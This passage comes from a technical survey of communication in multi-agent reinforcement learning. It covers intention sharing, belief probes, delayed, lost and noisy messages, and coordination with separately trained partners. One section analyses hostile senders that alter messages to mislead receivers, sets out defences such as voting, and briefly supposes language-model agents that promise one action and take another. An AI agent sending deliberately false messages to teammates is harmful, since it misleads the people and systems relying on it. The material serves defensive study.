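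Another of their tests would suit intention sharing. In the task with made-up facts, they changed a fact that only the sender could see, had the sender write a new message, and kept the receiver's other input the same. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%. In a team, the experimenter would change the sender's private goal and check whether the receiver switches to the action that suits the new goal.

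A message may also help for reasons unrelated to its content, such as giving the receiver more computation. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate these effects with a simple sum:

(present message − none) = (other example's message − none) + (present message − other example's message)

They applied it to language models that pass on their working memory while solving mathematics problems. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

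| Model and test | Total effect | Effect of another example's message | Effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the total is near zero because two larger effects cancel out. In the last row, most of the gain remains when the message is about a different problem. The samples were small (40 to 100 problems), and the content effect for the 8B model on competition mathematics could be zero.

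Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the sender's. The right content helped, but the receiver could produce it without the sender. An equivalent control for intention sharing would give the receiver its own forecast of the sender's plan.

*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) studies models that communicate in ordinary text. It reruns the receiver with one message changed and the rest of the conversation fixed, then replaces selected internal activations to find which ones carry the effect of that change.

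### Testing the belief

As the example of reversed labels showed, a receiver can respond usefully to messages and still have a wrong belief about the sender. If the receiver has an explicit belief output, the experimenter can score it on new episodes by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal. Scores closer to zero are better. With the 90% channel and equally likely goals, the results are:

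| Belief in the goal that the message names | Receiver goes to | Success | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Either target at random | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | The less probable target | 0.9 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | The less probable target | 0.9 | −0.47 |
| 0.1 | The more probable target | 0.9 | −2.08 |

The last three receivers earn the same reward, but only the first of them, with a belief of 0.9, is accurate. The second is overconfident, and the third has its labels reversed.

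Many receivers have only a hidden state, so the experimenter trains a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the goal from it. The experimenter freezes the trained team, records the receiver's hidden states and the sender's true goals, then trains the probe on some episodes and tests it on others. The probe is usually linear, because a more powerful one may compute the goal itself from inputs stored in the hidden state. The experimenter should also probe an untrained receiver, because Kuo and colleagues recovered beliefs from an untrained network. Another control is to run the team with messages from other episodes. If the probe is just as accurate, the receiver is getting the goal from the sender's behaviour and not from its messages. A probe cannot detect reversed labels, because it learns its own mapping from hidden states to goals.

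Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, probed agents that cook with partners, some of whom are faster at preparing ingredients and others at serving soup. The agent has a GRU, learns only from reward and can tell its partner which job to do. At the start of an episode, linear probes predicted the partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random data. Their accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner work. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign jobs, and much lower for agents that could not influence their partners. These agents inferred abilities from behaviour, not goals from messages, but the result agrees with Lambrechts and colleagues' finding that recurrent networks mainly keep information that helps them act.

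### A goal that the probe can read but the policy does not use

A successful probe shows that the receiver's hidden state contains information about the sender's goal, but not that this information affects the receiver's actions. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, one for what the receiver sees and one for the sender's goal. If the policy gives the second number a weight of zero, a probe can recover the goal perfectly while the receiver acts as if it had no message. The information may be a by-product of how the network processes its inputs, or the receiver may have learned to infer the goal but not how to act on it.

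Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put a number on the mismatch. Let b be the belief that a probe reads from the agent, and v(s, a) the value to the agent of the state that follows action a in state s. The gap for the chosen action a is

R = maxₐ′ E_b[v(s, a′)] − E_b[v(s, a)]

In the two-target game, a receiver that assigns probability 0.9 to A expects a reward of 0.9 from going to B and 0.1 from going to A. If it goes to A, its gap is 0.8.

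In one study, a single language model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key and pass through a door in a small grid. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned. Even in steps where every probe was correct both before and after reasoning, the gap was 0.514 before and 0.288 after. In three example failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

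The exact sizes are uncertain because Okcu and colleagues had to estimate v from the model's choices. Their estimate predicted 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for uniform guessing among four actions. The better fit after reasoning may explain part of the fall in the gap.

The direct test is to change the hidden state and see whether the action changes. Okcu and colleagues could easily decode information from a model's activations, but editing those activations gave them little control over its action. Transplanting the model's reasoning text from another decision did redirect the action. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing internal features that mattered to both the probe and a language model's output changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

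A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Probes could recover the count from some parts of the last layer that no longer affected the answer. They recovered little from parts of the middle layers, yet replacing those parts changed the answer. A receiver might likewise use a teammate's goal in a form that a linear probe cannot recover, so the experimenter should test whether changing the hidden state changes the receiver's behavior even when the probe fails.

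## When a message no longer matches the sender's plan

A team can learn a good convention and still fail when there is a *message-plan mismatch*, meaning that the received message does not describe what the sender goes on to do. The sender may have changed its plan, or the link may have delayed or damaged the message. A faulty or hostile sender may also announce something it never planned to do.

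### Two cars at a crossroads

A message can become false because both sides respond to it. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest*, give the example of two cars that reach a crossroads together. With some made-up rewards for the team, their situation looks like this:

| | Car 2 waits | Car 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 waits | 0 | 1 |
| Car 1 moves | 1 | −5 |

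Both cars plan to wait and announce "wait". Each then expects the other to give way, so both move instead and the team gets −5. If only car 1 announces "wait" and keeps to it, car 2 moves and the team gets 1.

Liu and colleagues call this *message deceiving*, although neither car means to deceive and both messages were true when sent. They write agent 1's first plan as ũ₁ = π(o₁) and its final action, which also depends on agent 2's message, as u₁ = π(o₁, ũ₂). Message deceiving occurs when either agent's final action differs from its plan (ũ₁ ≠ u₁ or ũ₂ ≠ u₂). The mismatch does harm only if the final actions are worth less than the planned ones. If just one car had changed its plan, its message still wouldn't have matched its action, but the team would have earned 1 instead of 0.

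A second exchange does not help if both cars follow the same rule. They would both announce "move", then both switch to "wait", and keep alternating. Choosing at random helps only slightly. If each car moves with probability p after receiving "wait", the expected reward is 2p(1 − p) − 5p² = 2p − 7p², which has a maximum of about 0.14 at p = 1/7.

### The leader-follower forest

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to send plans in one direction only. Their method arranges the agents in one or more trees, a "forest", at every time step:

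1. All the agents share encoded observations, and each forms a provisional plan.
2. An attention network computes wᵢⱼ, a measure of how much agent i's decision depends on agent j. Each agent's weights for its teammates add up to 1.
3. Each agent gets a score ρᵢ, which is the total weight that others give it minus the total it gives them. The agent with the highest score becomes the first leader.
4. Among the agents without a place, the algorithm finds the one that depends most on an agent already in the forest. If it depends on nobody else more strongly, it becomes that agent's follower. Otherwise, the unplaced agent with the highest score starts a new tree.
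5. The leaders choose their actions first. Each follower receives the actions of the agents above it in its tree, makes its own choice, and passes that on. Nobody changes a choice after sending it.

Suppose three cars have these weights:

| | Weight on car 1 | Weight on car 2 | Weight on car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Car 2 | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |
| Car 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |

The columns add up to 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, so the scores are 0.6, −0.1 and −0.5. Car 1 leads, and both other cars follow it because each depends on it most. Cars 2 and 3 then choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. If car 1 announces that it will wait, both may move and collide. The forest therefore prevents false announcements but not every kind of miscoordination.

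The agents learn their action values from the shared reward. A separate reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the weights that determine the forest. Its reward combines the estimated value of the situation under that forest with the increase in the agents' confidence after they receive messages. An agent is confident when its best action has a much higher value than its second best.

The researchers tested the forest method on a grid with eight predators and eight prey. Two neighbouring predators must act together to make a catch, which earns 10, and a predator that tries alone incurs a penalty. The method learned the task at every penalty they tried. CommNet failed once the penalty reached 1.25, and Intention Sharing, whose agents all exchange forecasts at once, also failed. The forest method also did best on four difficult StarCraft maps.

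A comparison of ways to share plans gives better evidence about the direction of messages, because the competing methods also sent plans. With a penalty of 2.25, agents failed when they all exchanged plans and then revised them, and also when they shared no plans. Agents that decided one after another in a line learned steadily. They learned faster at first than agents in the forest, but the agents in the forest ended with a higher return.

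Liu and colleagues conclude from such results that message deceiving is widespread. They do not report how often agents' final actions differed from their announced plans, which would have tested that conclusion directly. The benefit of the forest also depends on the learning algorithm. With QMIX, a version without the forest learned faster on two of the StarCraft maps, although the version with the forest did best on a larger map.

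### Negotiating who goes first

SeqComm, in which agents choose an order and then decide in turn, also prevents agents from revising plans they have announced. In the published version of that work, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Multi-Level Communication*, use a one-step game to show why the order matters. Agent A chooses a row, agent B chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell. The averages show what each choice earns if the other agent acts at random:

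| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| a₂ | −6 | 8 | 0 | 0.67 |
| a₃ | −6 | 0 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Average for B | 0 | 4.67 | 4.67 | |

Early in training, A acts roughly at random, so b₁ looks like B's worst choice even though it is part of the best pair. If B goes first, it tends to settle on b₂ or b₃, and A's best reply earns 8. If A goes first, a₁ looks best, and B can then learn that b₁ earns 12. Over ten training runs, the team reached the best solution when A went first, but tended to get stuck on a worse one when B went first or both chose at once.

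In SeqComm, the agent that predicts the highest return from deciding first does so. To predict this return, each agent samples two random orders for its teammates, uses its learned model of the environment to forecast 20 steps for each order, and averages the returns. In one StarCraft battle, a unit that had just come close to an enemy got to decide first. Its teammates then stopped wandering and attacked the same enemy.

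Ding and colleagues prove that if the agents update their policies one at a time, in any order, with an algorithm called TRPO, the team's expected return never falls and eventually converges. The team may still not reach a good solution, since a team stuck at 8 satisfies this guarantee. The proof also does not fully cover the tested system, where all the agents share the same network weights, so updating one agent changes the others.

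Another theorem bounds how far the model's predicted return can fall below the true return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the model's error per step is 0.01, and the policies have not changed since the model's data was collected, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 198. The highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in this example. The support for negotiating the order therefore comes from the experiments.

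The experiments covered nine StarCraft maps on which agents could see only a short distance and could not see their allies. SeqComm won more games than TarMAC on every map, and both did better than MAPPO, which sends no messages. In a version where agents communicate only with nearby teammates, the researchers replaced the negotiated order with a random one at each step. On most maps, the random order did worse than sharing observations but not actions.

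In the earlier version of the paper, however, teams with fixed or random orders beat TarMAC in most of its tasks. Liu and colleagues' agents also did better with random trees than with no messages. A poor order can therefore be better than sending no messages but still worse than sharing only observations.

### What taking turns costs

Negotiating the order in which agents decide adds to the delay from deciding in turn. In the full version of SeqComm, a team of ten needs one exchange of observations, up to nine exchanges of predicted returns to settle the order, and nine messages in sequence to pass on the actions. If each exchange or message takes 5 milliseconds, the team waits up to 95 milliseconds before it can act. The local version exchanges predicted returns only once.

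A forest is quicker because agents at the same level decide at the same time. A forest with three levels needs only two rounds to pass on actions, however many agents it has. Liu and colleagues can also limit its depth by moving the lowest agents up to new parents. They found that a moderate limit saved time and sped up learning, because there were fewer forests to explore. When the limit was too strict, the agents hardly shared their plans.

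A leader also has to choose before it knows what its followers will do. Suppose car 2 is an ambulance, and the team earns 3 if it goes first. If car 1 leads without knowing this, it may go first, and the team will earn only 1. A leader therefore needs its followers' observations before it decides, and both methods provide them. *非全知环境中的多智能体双向通讯顺序决策模型*, a Chinese paper on sequential decisions, explicitly describes agents passing intended actions forward along the order and observations back.

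*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) keeps the order but changes what the messages contain. It trains them to improve later decisions rather than to carry more information.

Keeping a promise can also be a mistake when the plan covers several steps. Car 2 should stop if a pedestrian steps out in front of it, even if it has announced that it will move. It then has to send a correction in time for the other cars to adjust.

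### Late messages

Taking turns works only if each agent's action is known to the later agents before they choose their own. When a message takes longer than a decision step to arrive, the receiver has to judge whether the sender is still following the plan in it. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes imperfections such as this delay as important but less studied than other aspects of communication.

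The crossroads shows how a receiver should discount an old message. Suppose car 1 always leads. It is equally likely to plan to wait or to move, and its plan changes with probability 0.05 at each step. A message that is d steps old is then still right with probability

q = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵈ

If car 2 receives "wait" and moves, its expected reward is q − 5(1 − q) = 6q − 5. If it waits instead, the expected reward is 1 − q. It should therefore move only if q is above 6/7, or about 0.857, which means that the message is at most three steps old. If it receives "move", it should always wait. The table gives the average reward over both messages:

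| Age of message | Probability that it is still right | Car 2 treats it as new | Car 2 allows for its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 step | 0.950 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 steps | 0.865 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 steps | 0.795 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 10 steps | 0.674 | −0.14 | 0.50 |

Without messages, car 2 would always wait and earn 0.50 on average. A receiver that treats a five-step-old message as new therefore does worse than one that gets no messages. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIC*, found that stale messages could also be worse than no communication in trained teams.

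One response is to send information that goes out of date slowly. In *CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025), each message contains the time it was sent, a summary of the sender's history, and an "intent" vector. The intent vector is trained to help predict the sender's next actions and to change little from one step to the next. However, the network that predicts these actions also receives the sender's later observations, so accurate predictions do not prove that the intent vector alone contains the plan.

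The receiver gives more weight to senders whose intents are relevant to its own, then multiplies each weight by γᵈ, where d is the message's age. The 0.9ᵈ in the crossroads example has the same form, and its base, 0.9, depends on how often plans change.

The researchers trained their teams without delays and tested them with delays on six StarCraft maps. Averaged over the maps, the percentages of games won were:

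| Method | Fixed delay of 3 steps | Fixed delay of 5 steps | Varying delay, average 3 | Varying delay, average 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDe | 64% | 59% | 67% | 61% |
| TarMAC | 44% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| NDQ | 35% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| T2MAC | 33% | 29% | 36% | 31% |
| MAIC | 28% | 25% | 30% | 27% |

Even without delays, CoDe did better than most of these methods, so not all of its lead comes from handling delay. Its performance drops less than TarMAC's as the fixed delay grows from 3 to 5 steps, which is more relevant evidence of how well it handles delay.

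Discounting messages by age helped less than choosing whom to listen to by matching intents. On three maps with varying delays, removing the age discount lowered performance by 4 to 5 percentage points, while removing intent matching lowered it by 26 points on one map and 8 to 11 on the others. CoDe did slightly worse with fixed delays than with varying ones. Song, Lin and colleagues explain that when all messages are equally old, the discount reduces all their weights equally, so each agent relies more on itself.

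### Deciding whether a late message is worth using

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, score a late message by its *gain* minus λ times its *delay cost*, where λ is a weight. The gain is the estimated return with the message minus the estimated return without it. The delay cost measures how far the receiver's action probabilities differ from what they would be with an up-to-date message.

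Their method, CDCMA, uses this score in three steps:

1. A receiver predicts the score for each teammate and requests messages only from those with a positive score.
2. Each sender forecasts its own observations and includes the forecast in its message, so that the message is still useful when it arrives.
3. The receiver combines the messages that have arrived, giving more weight to those that are relevant and had a high score at the time of the request.

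The table shows the percentage of games won on two StarCraft maps. Each message took between one and five steps to arrive, with longer delays more common in the harder setting:

| Method | First map: easiest delays | Hardest delays | Second map: easiest delays | Hardest delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCMA | 87.5% | 63.3% | 92.2% | 73.4% |
| TGCNet, designed for links without delay | 63.3% | 49.2% | 66.4% | 44.5% |
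| CoDe | 58.6% | 24.2% | 32.8% | 25.0% |

Even CDCMA lost 19 to 24 points as delays grew. Its lead over CoDe is hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues wrote their own version of CoDe. That version won at most 35% of games on the second map, while Song, Lin and colleagues reported 50% to 62% on that map with average delays of three to five steps. The gap between CDCMA and TGCNet is more reliable because Gao and colleagues used the official TGCNet code.

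Removing the forecasts reduced CDCMA's performance more than removing any other part. In a predator-prey task, five-step forecasts, which matched the longest delay, worked best, and ten-step forecasts did worse. A forecast sent over a slow link therefore has to extend to the time when the receiver will use it, which adds a constraint to the usual trade-off between length and accuracy.

Sending more messages can cause delay. Li and colleagues treat the communication link as a queue shared by all the agents. Their agents predict their own future movements and adjust how often they send messages according to how much their intent has changed and how long the queue is. *VIL2C* (2025) instead gives the most valuable messages more of the link's capacity so that they arrive sooner. Its receivers also adjust how long they wait for messages based on what has already arrived.

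### Lost messages

If a message never arrives, the receiver should carry its old belief forward and allow for a possible change of plan. How much it should allow depends on when the sender normally speaks. Suppose a sender's goal changes with probability 0.1 at each step and the link loses 20% of messages. If the sender reports its goal at every step, a missing report leaves a 10% chance that the goal has just changed. If it reports only changes, silence usually means that nothing has changed. The chance of a lost change is then

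(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.02

If a sender reports only changes to its goal and one report is lost, the receiver may rely on the old goal for the rest of the task. This is a risk for language-model agents that announce a sub-goal only when they switch to a new one. Repeating the current goal every few steps gives the receiver more chances to correct the error. If each message has a 20% chance of being lost and losses are independent, the chance of losing all three of three copies is 0.8%. Repetition helps much less if the link fails for long periods.

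CoDe's receivers reuse the latest message when no new one arrives. Gao and colleagues assume that every message eventually arrives and leave lost messages to future work. DIRECT, a method published by Yao, Liu and colleagues in 2026, targets teams with intermittent communication.

An agent that can see its teammates can also fall back on inferring their plans, as in Wu and colleagues' AIM method. Receivers should also train with some messages missing, so that they have already seen empty inputs when the link fails.

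### Noisy messages

Noise changes messages at random. Its effect depends on how the receiver acts on a wrong message, so a leader can sometimes choose a plan that does less harm if the message is misread. Suppose the link turns "wait" into "move", or the reverse, 10% of the time, and car 2 trusts whatever it receives. If car 1 waits, an error makes both cars wait, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If car 1 moves, an error makes both cars move, and the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so car 1 should wait.

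*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Herm, a method that makes messages harder to corrupt. Herm represents each object, property and value in an observation as a long vector. It combines these vectors by fixed rules, so a receiver can separate them and read the content. A message usually has 128 or 256 numbers and describes the sender's current observation and last four actions.

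Long random vectors resist noise because they are very different from one another. Two random vectors of 256 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in absolute value. A message vector with random noise of equal magnitude added still has a similarity of about 0.71 with the original, so the original remains easy to identify. Combining many vectors in one message makes each one harder to identify, which is why Herm did poorly with only 32 numbers.

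The researchers tested whether similar observations still produced similar messages after adding noise. In a foraging task, the rank correlation between observation similarity and message similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.62 at the highest noise level with Herm's encoding, and from 0.86 to 0.44 with a neural encoding. Herm's messages report what the sender has seen and done, so even when a message arrives intact, the sender may not follow the plan a receiver infers from it.

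### False messages from a faulty or hostile sender

One bad sender can do harm out of proportion to its share of the team. Suppose car 2 meets one of ten other cars at random, and each announces "wait". Nine of them do wait, but the tenth moves. If car 2 trusts the message, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, compared with 1 if all the cars were honest. Trusting the message is still better than always waiting, which would earn only 0.1.

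If two of the ten cars are bad, trusting the message earns −0.2 and waiting earns 0.2. Car 2 should then ignore all ten, so the eight that send accurate messages no longer benefit from communicating. The effect is this large because a collision earns −5. One bad sender would matter much less in a task where a wrong response carried only a small penalty.

Song, Yao and colleagues measured the effect of false content in trained teams. An attacker made limited changes to messages, chosen to shift the receivers' decisions as far as possible. They compared Herm with CroMAC, which is designed to certify that a receiver's decision is robust, and with MAIC combined with AME, a defence that uses many subsets of the messages. The table shows success rates under a one-step attack:

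| Task | Method | No attack | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5m_large | CroMAC | 16.3% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| | MAIC with AME | 48.9% | 44.1% | 15.1% |
| | Herm | 67.2% | 58.3% | 18.6% |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | CroMAC | 64.5% | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| | MAIC with AME | 77.8% | 60.8% | 6.2% |
| | Herm | 79.0% | 68.5% | 25.1% |
| Hallway, four agents | CroMAC | 99.3% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
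| | MAIC with AME | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Herm | 100.0% | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Herm held up well in Hallway, but in StarCraft the strongest attack cut its success by more than two thirds. Under an attack that changed messages in five smaller steps, it sometimes did slightly worse than MAIC with AME. These results cover altered messages in general and do not separate out the harm from a single bad sender.

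### Defences and what they assume

Song, Yao and colleagues describe several existing defences, each of which depends on some assumption about the attack or the team:

| Defence | How it works | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A model of normal messages, or a trained classifier, identifies suspicious ones | False messages look normal |
| Restoration | The receiver detects a false message and reconstructs the true one | The receiver has too little other information |
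| Adversarial training | Receivers train against an artificial attacker | The real attack is of a different kind |
| Redundancy | The receiver makes decisions from many subsets of the messages | Each message contains something that no other does |

Redundant messages can guarantee some protection against a false one if the receiver takes a vote. Suppose it has nine messages, one of them false. It chooses an action for every possible set of three messages, which gives 84 votes. The false message appears in 28 of the sets, and the other 56 contain only true messages. An action with more than 42 votes must therefore have at least 15 votes from those 56 sets. If the receiver chooses the same action for all 56, the false message cannot change the result.

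With two false messages, only 35 of the 84 sets are clean, so the guarantee no longer holds. Sets of two restore it, because 21 of the 36 are clean. Smaller sets tolerate more false messages, but each vote uses less information. The guarantee covers only the influence of false messages, not whether the winning action is good, and it requires a reliable limit on the number of bad senders.

Leaving out messages does harm in Hallway because all the agents have to arrive together. Song, Yao and colleagues say that AME does not suit such small teams, where every message is essential. This may not fully explain the 5.3% in the table, because in the M2I2 experiments, which did not use AME, MAIC also gained nothing from messages in Hallway.

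Voting has a more basic weakness for intention sharing. Several agents may be able to report where an enemy is, but only car 1 can report whether it plans to wait, so there are no other reports to outvote its message. A receiver has to check such a message against the sender's behaviour.

A receiver can check a message against the sender's actions while the sender is still acting. In the grid example, a message that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 that the goal is A. If the sender then steps towards B, that step is about 7.4 times as probable if the goal is B than if it is A, and the receiver's belief in A falls to 0.55. A second step towards B lowers it to 0.14. A hostile sender can avoid detection by delaying its turn towards B, so this check is of little use to a receiver that must commit early.

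A receiver can also keep a record of whether a sender kept its past promises. Suppose it starts with a 90% belief that a car is reliable. Reliable cars keep their promises 95% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. The chance that the car will keep its next promise is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, which is high enough to act on at the crossroads. After one broken promise, the belief that the car is reliable falls to 0.47 and the chance that it will keep its next promise to 0.71. Car 2 should then wait until the other car has kept three promises in a row, which raises the chance to 0.89.

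A receiver could keep the same record for language-model agents that promise one action and take another. But a hostile sender can build up trust and then break a promise only when the stakes are high. An honest sender can also look unreliable if its messages arrive late, because "wait" may reach car 2 after the sender has, for good reason, changed its plan to "move". Messages should carry the time they were sent and the step they refer to, so the receiver can compare each promise with the right action.

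## Working with teammates trained separately

An honest sender with a perfect link can still fail with a new partner, because separate training runs of the two-target game can settle on opposite conventions. Agents earn 1 with the partners they trained with but average 0.5 with partners drawn at random from separate runs, the same as a team that sends no messages.

Larger codes have the same problem. With k goals and k symbols, two codes chosen at random agree on one goal on average, whatever k is. The receiver then identifies the goal 1/k of the time, no better than guessing. If wrong responses carry a penalty, acting on messages from a separately trained teammate can be worse than ignoring them.

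### Measuring cross-play

*Self-play* tests agents with the partners they trained with, and *cross-play* tests them with partners from separate runs. The experimenter trains several teams and tries every sender with every receiver. Here are four runs of the two-target game, two with each convention:

| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | Receiver 3 | Receiver 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 (0 means A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
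| Sender 2 (0 means A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender 3 (0 means B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sender 4 (0 means B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, which is 1. The cross-play score is the average of the other 12 entries, which is 0.33. Four runs are too few for a reliable estimate of the true average of 0.5. All four runs even have a 1 in 8 chance of ending up with the same convention, which would give a cross-play score of 1.

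In *zero-shot coordination*, separate developers agree on a training method but nothing else, and their agents must cooperate the first time they meet. Most tests only change the random seed of one program, although separate developers would also write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in code matter by training 11 competent versions of one method on Yokai, a cooperative game about grouping hidden cards by colour. The versions differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This supports changing only the seed in tests, but only for one method and one game.

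Separately trained agents can score poorly in cross-play even when their conventions don't clash. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents in the original Overcooked cooking game often failed with new partners because they reached unfamiliar situations. They collected situations from games between separately trained agents and used them as starting points for training, while keeping each agent with its usual partner. In one kitchen, this raised the cross-play score from 59 to 140.

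Later experiments used kitchens where agents need to communicate. In the simplest "grounded" layout, only one agent can see which recipe to cook, and the other has to cook it. The first agent can press a button that displays the recipe but reduces the reward, or it can signal without a penalty, for example by leaving an ingredient on a counter. Ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with the partners they trained with. With partners from other training runs they scored −55, because cooks that misread the signals stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Training on unfamiliar situations raised the second score only to −17.

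### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Ordinary training settles on one of the nine, but strangers trained this way match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

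Other-Play needs a list of the task's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the task unchanged. In each training episode:

1. The algorithm draws a random relabelling φ for each agent.
2. Each agent observes and acts through its own relabelling.
3. The agents learn from the shared reward as usual.

This maximises the average return with a randomly relabelled partner, E[J(π¹, φ(π²))].

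In the two-target game, Other-Play swaps the partner's symbols half the time. A code earns 0.5 + 0.5sr without the swap and 0.5 − 0.5sr with it, so every code averages 0.5. The method removes the reward for a private code but cannot establish a shared one. If the sender could also reveal its goal openly for a 0.2 reduction in reward, the agents would learn to do that and earn 0.8 with any partner trained the same way.

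The list of symmetries has to be complete. Suppose the sender can also stay silent, and the designer lists the swap of symbols but not the swap of targets. The code "send either symbol for A and nothing for B" still earns 1 in training, and another run may learn the reverse. Something similar happened in Hanabi, where the researchers listed the permutations of the five card colours, and one agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

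Other-Play still helped greatly in Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25:

| Training | Own partner | Partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The added task was to predict whether each card was playable. This encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards, and the task on its own did at least as well as Other-Play.

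In the grounded kitchen, Other-Play scored 122 in self-play and 4 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues point out that each layout has its own symmetries, so a designer has to work them out for each one. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) applies the same kind of symmetry to learned messages.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that does not need a list of symmetries. It trains agents to interpret past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, while expecting everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from then on. If π₀ acts at random, the agent infers nothing about what a partner knows from the partner's choices. It can then use only *grounded* information, which the environment guarantees to be true. For example, a Hanabi hint that a card is green is true whoever gives it.

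Training has five steps:

1. A belief network learns from games played by π₀ to predict what an agent cannot see.
2. At each decision in later training, the algorithm samples a possible hidden state from this network.
3. A simulator plays forward from that imagined state, with the partner following π₁.
4. The resulting reward, plus the estimated value of the next situation, becomes the training target for the agent's action.
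5. Once π₁ is trained, it can replace π₀, and the process repeats to produce a "level 2" policy, and so on.

In a game used to test the idea, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The reward is 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no penalty, or remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, which reduces the reward by 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1. Self-play agents used the bulb, and pairs from different training runs earned 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Level 1 agents removed the barrier and earned 5 with every partner.

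In Hanabi, level 1 agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so agents can play well without conventions. Level 4 agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents with the same network scored 24.14 and 21.77. Agents at higher levels can infer things from a partner's choices because they assume the partner follows the level below rather than a random policy.

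Off-belief learning needs a simulator that can start from an imagined state, and each level adds more training. The proof that separate runs reach the same policy requires agents to take turns. The method gives no meaning to the symbols in the two-target game either, because a random sender's messages leave the receiver's belief at 0.5. Its developers acknowledge that it also cannot form a new convention during a game.

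### Training with varied partners

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play does this with a collection of self-play agents, including copies saved earlier in their training. In Gessler and colleagues' grounded kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play scored 46 in cross-play, the best of the methods they tested, but only 64 in self-play. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger collection might do better. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi, but it did not produce good cross-play.

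*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) varies the partners used to train the belief network instead of those used to train the policy. It trains belief networks on Hanabi games played by several policies and tests them on a policy they have not seen.

Variety cannot help a receiver that has no way to identify its partner's convention. If half of the senders in the two-target game use each convention and there is only one round, the receiver can do no better than 0.5. Suppose instead that the same pair plays ten rounds and both agents see whether each one succeeded. The result depends on how they respond to failure:

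| Response to a failed round | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Neither agent changes its code | 0.50 |
| Only the receiver changes its code | 0.95 |
| Both agents change their codes | 0.50 |
| Each agent changes its code with probability ½ | 0.90 |

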